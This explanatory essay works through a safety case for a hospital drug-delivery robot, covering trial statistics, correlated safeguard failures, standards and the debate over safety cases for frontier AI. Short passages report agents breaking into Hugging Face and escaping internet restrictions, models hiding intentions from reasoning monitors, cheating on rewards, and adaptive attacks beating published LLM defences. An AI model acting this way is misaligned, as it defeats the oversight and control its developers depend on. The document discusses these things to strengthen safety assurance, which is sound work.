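Builders more often need to know which of two controllers is better, and researchers who work with physical robots can seldom run many trials. Suppose the old controller completes 6 of 10 test trips and the new one completes 9. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 30 per cent of the time. If they completed 30 and 45 of 50 trips, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in a thousand comparisons. Detecting a small difference between good controllers takes many more trips. The builder needs about 430 with each controller to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 90 to 95 per cent.

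The builder can learn more from a small number of trips. Both controllers should start from the same positions, in random order, and the person who scores the trips shouldn't know which controller is driving. Otherwise the new one may get easier trips or more lenient scores. Kress-Gazit and colleagues, in a 2024 guide to evaluating robots, also recommend reporting the test conditions in detail and describing how the robot failed. A controller that fails by stopping early is preferable to one that fails by hitting a bed, even if both complete 9 trips in 10.

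Researchers who check the results as they come in and stop once the new controller is ahead are more likely to declare a difference where none exists. Checking after each of five equal batches raises the chance of this error from 5 per cent to about 14. In 2025, Snyder and colleagues at Princeton and the Toyota Research Institute published a test that allows for repeated checking. Researchers can check after every pair of trials and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, while keeping the error rate at the level they chose.

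### What each method can contribute

No trial of affordable length can support the hospital's limit of one contact in 100,000 trips by itself, so the rest of the evidence has to come from the methods that engineers applied to the parts. Each covers something different, and several can fail without anyone noticing:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | How people evaluate it | How failure shows |
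|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the whole system | A limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence | Trials are independent and resemble real use | Number and variety of trials | A kind of accident that never occurred in the trial |
| Proof about code | The code meets its specification on every input | The specification, compiler and hardware are right | Share of problems proved, planted bugs | Wrong behaviour while every check passes |
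| Proof about a neural network | No forbidden output within a region of inputs | Real inputs fall within the region | Share of properties settled in the time allowed | A confident mistake on an unfamiliar image |
| Statistical certificate for a language model | A limit on the failure rate for one family of prompts | Users' requests resemble the family | Random samples from the family | Misread requests with unusual wording |
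| Types, data labels and permissions | Forbidden actions never run | Rules and labels are right, and nothing bypasses them | Attacks stopped, tasks lost | Blocked errands, or harm that the rules allow |
| Safety filter | The machine stays within safe states | Sensors, brakes and timing match the model | Collisions and interventions, in simulation and on hardware | A collision, or a robot that won't move |
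| Conformal prediction | The right option survives at a chosen rate | New requests resemble the calibration set | How often the right option survives, questions asked | Constant questions, or the wrong bed without a question |
| Human review | Nothing in advance, only a measured catch rate | Reviewers stay as alert as when someone measured them | Planted errors | Approvals that look normal in the log |

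The usual benchmarks for these methods measure how often a tool succeeds on prepared problems, and they leave out much of what a buyer pays for. They give code and network verifiers a finished specification, although writing one may be the hardest part of the job. Benchmark scores also don't measure how much time a tool saves engineers or nurses. A robot can avoid collisions by staying on its charger, so the hospital should always look at collisions and completed deliveries together.

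Maintenance is also missing. If the supplier updates the planner every 90 days, no version will complete a 150-day trial. The safety filter's proof stays valid after an update, but a robot controlled by one large network from camera to wheels would need a new trial each time.

Attackers cause a different problem because they study a defence and adapt to it. None of the 588 attack runs against CaMeL succeeded. By the 3/n rule, this suggests a success rate of at most 0.5 per cent, but only for attackers who pick at random from the same kinds of attack. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned their attacks to 12 published defences for language models and beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. A fair test of the robot's permissions would give skilled attackers the design documents and several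 weeks.

### A short assurance case for the robot

Somebody has to combine all this evidence into an argument for or against letting the robot onto the wards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that the work starts with a system boundary, which contains whatever the builder is responsible for and leaves out the environment. Here the boundary contains the robot, its software and the nurse's supervision. If the builder left the nurse outside, nobody would have to show that she has time to watch the screen. If the builder included the pharmacy, the case would have to cover the pharmacist's mistakes, which the builder can't control.

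The next step is to state the conditions of use. The robot works on eight wards, indoors, and waits for an hour after cleaners mop a floor. According to Long, safety engineers usually consider intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. That is reasonable for collisions, but a robot that carries drugs needs a second case about theft and tampering, and a third about giving patients the wrong medicine.

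The main claim is that, in its first year under these conditions, the moving robot touches a person on fewer than 1 trip in 100,000. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone gets in the robot's way on at most 1 trip in 20 | 80 encounters in 2,000 supervised trips | The wards don't become busier |
| 2. Fewer than 1 in 5,000 of those encounters escape every safeguard | Staged encounters, deliberate sensor faults | Staged encounters resemble real ones |
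| 3. Once a safeguard detects the person, the robot stops in time | Proof of the braking code, brake tests on every type of floor | Braking of at least 1 m/s², reaction within 0.2 s |
| 4. The robot runs the software that engineers tested and verified | A signature check at start-up | Nobody has stolen the signing key |

The argument rests on the calculation 1/20 × 1/5,000 = 1/100,000. Claims 3 and 4 connect detection to stopping: claim 3 contains the proof, and claim 4 connects that proof to the actual robot in the corridor. The calculation makes no allowance for brake failure, so a real case would need a stricter claim 2 to leave some of the margin for it.

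Laying out the argument this way shows which evidence is worth improving. The 80 encounters are enough for claim 1, since the true rate is very probably below 4.8 per cent. A better proof of the braking code would add little. Claim 2 is the weakest part of the case because it depends on how often several safeguards fail at once.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the safety filter misses 1 encounter in 100, and the nurse, watching the camera picture on her screen, misses 1 in 10. Her rate is optimistic, because people quickly tire of approving requests. If the two fail independently, 1 encounter in 1,000 gets past both.

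But the filter and the screen use pictures from the same computer. Suppose that in 0.5 per cent of encounters this computer has frozen, so both show the corridor as it was before the patient stepped into it. The combined miss rate is then

0.005 + 0.995 × (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.006

or 6 in 1,000. If the 1 in 100 and the 1 in 10 already include the frozen pictures, the result is about 5.5 in 1,000, which is hardly better. At 6 in 1,000, with an encounter on 1 trip in 20, the robot would touch someone about every 17 days. Claim 2 is false by a factor of 30.

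The same formula shows which repairs would help:

| Change | Encounters that escape every safeguard |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 in 1,000 |
| A filter that misses a tenth as many | 5.1 in 1,000 |
| A nurse who misses a tenth as many | 5.1 in 1,000 |
| Frozen pictures a tenth as common | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| An added ultrasonic sensor, wired straight to the brakes, that misses 1 in 50 | 0.12 in 1,000 |

Years of work on the filter would barely change the result, but adding a cheap sensor that shares nothing with the computer would lower the rate to 1 in 8,300, and claim 2 would then hold. The builder would have to show that the two share nothing, not even a power supply.

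Safeguards that share no parts can still fail together, because some situations are difficult for all of them. Suppose a tenth of encounters happen at night, when the filter misses 5.5 per cent and the nurse 55 per cent, compared with 0.5 and 5 per cent by day. Their average miss rates are still 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, but both miss about 3.3 in 1,000, more than three times the 1 in 1,000 expected if their failures were independent.

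In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Measuring each safeguard separately can't reveal how often they all fail together. The builder has to stage encounters with all the safeguards running and count how often every one fails. Showing directly that this happens in fewer than 1 in 5,000 encounters would take 15,000 staged encounters without a single joint failure. It takes less work to look for common causes of failure and trigger them on purpose, by freezing the picture, dimming the lights or cutting the power. These tests can show that a particular cause doesn't disable every safeguard,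 but only if an engineer has thought of that cause.

Developers of large models also rely on layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers, intended to reduce the company's dependence on any one safeguard, and acknowledges that monitoring works less well when a model leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning. A model trained to do this could evade every monitor that reads its reasoning, so several such monitors would add less protection than the same number of independent safeguards.

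### Current standards

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance and the people around it. It gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the developer has to consider, and calls for independent assessment, but sets no number of test miles and prescribes no technology. After release, developers have to keep measuring whether the case still holds. For the hospital robot, one such measure would be the share of trips with an encounter. If it rose from 4 to 8 per cent, the hospital would know that claim 1 was false before anyone was hurt.

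Aviation doesn't yet have a finished standard for machine learning. Engineers can trace a requirement to a line of ordinary code, but nobody can say which of a neural network's weights implement "report any aircraft ahead". A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, began work in 2019 and described the gaps in existing rules in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). Its draft standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, went out for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, 2025). The committee was then aiming to publish it in June 2026, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025).

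The standard missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group's page, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting guidance is due in June 2027, along with a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A builder can use the draft as a source of questions but can't yet claim to comply with it.

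Safety cases for the largest AI models are newer still. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could argue that existing models were incapable of causing a catastrophe. For more dangerous models, developers would have to argue that safeguards were effective or that the model wouldn't use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. The robot's safety case can use the first two kinds of argument. The builder can show that the robot is unable to exceed 1.2 metres per second if its gears prevent it, and the filter is a safeguard. It would be much harder to show that the planner would never use its abilities to cause harm.

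OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and escaped restrictions on internet access. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

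The guidelines themselves are mostly a list of controls. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises them:

- **Alignment training:** developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and should track whether it recognises tests, with limits that halt the work. Automated graders shouldn't see its reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its plans.
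- **Containment:** developers should use versions of the model from the current training run to attack their own sandboxes, and then close the gaps.
- **Monitoring:** software should watch the agents live, alert someone on call and pause a run before it does harm. Records of what the agents did should go into storage that nobody can edit.

The guidelines cover only training, not the use of a finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully carrying them out would put developers far ahead of current practice. A list of controls is not yet a safety case, which would also state how much risk remains and why that amount is acceptable. By November, OpenAI reported that it had added safety cases to its process.

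### Do safety cases fool the people who write them?

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and co-author of the experiment with 27 programs, has made this criticism of safety cases for years. She would rather have engineers search for ways a system could become dangerous.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, about a year after contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the case full of errors. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. But 30 years of flying by a small fleet was weak evidence about a rare fire, by the arithmetic of failure-free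 testing.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter, have the people who operate the equipment write them, and call them "risk cases". Some engineers have changed the form of the argument. In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, the writer lists reasons why a claim might be false and gains confidence only by ruling them out. For claim 2, the list might include frozen pictures, night shifts and patients lying on the floor. The person who has to sign can see which reasons nobody has ruled out.

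Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects more broadly to proposals that AI companies should have to convince outside auditors that a model is safe, and halt development until they do. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on personal judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and dangerous models would go ahead "with a stamp of approval". He also points out that a safety case about deployment doesn't cover theft of a model before its release. He would slow AI research by law now, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

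Hilton, Buhl and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Safety Cases*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, they argue that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, though they too list open questions about the method. One reply to Westover is that auditors already have to make these judgements, and a written argument at least lets people who disagree see the assumptions. That reply works only if critics can see the case and someone has the power to refuse it, and it doesn't answer his point about theory. Long, who comes from safety engineering, similarly thinks that applying these methods to advanced AI runs into unsolved scientific problems.

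The objection about theory is much weaker for the hospital robot, because its builder can list the ways it might hit someone, measure the brakes and stage the encounters. The pressure to continue is just as real, since by the end of the trial the hospital will have paid for the robot and rearranged its wards around it. Before the trial, the hospital should write down which results would keep the robot out, such as any contact with a patient or a single joint miss in the staged encounters. It should give the final decision to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the outcome.
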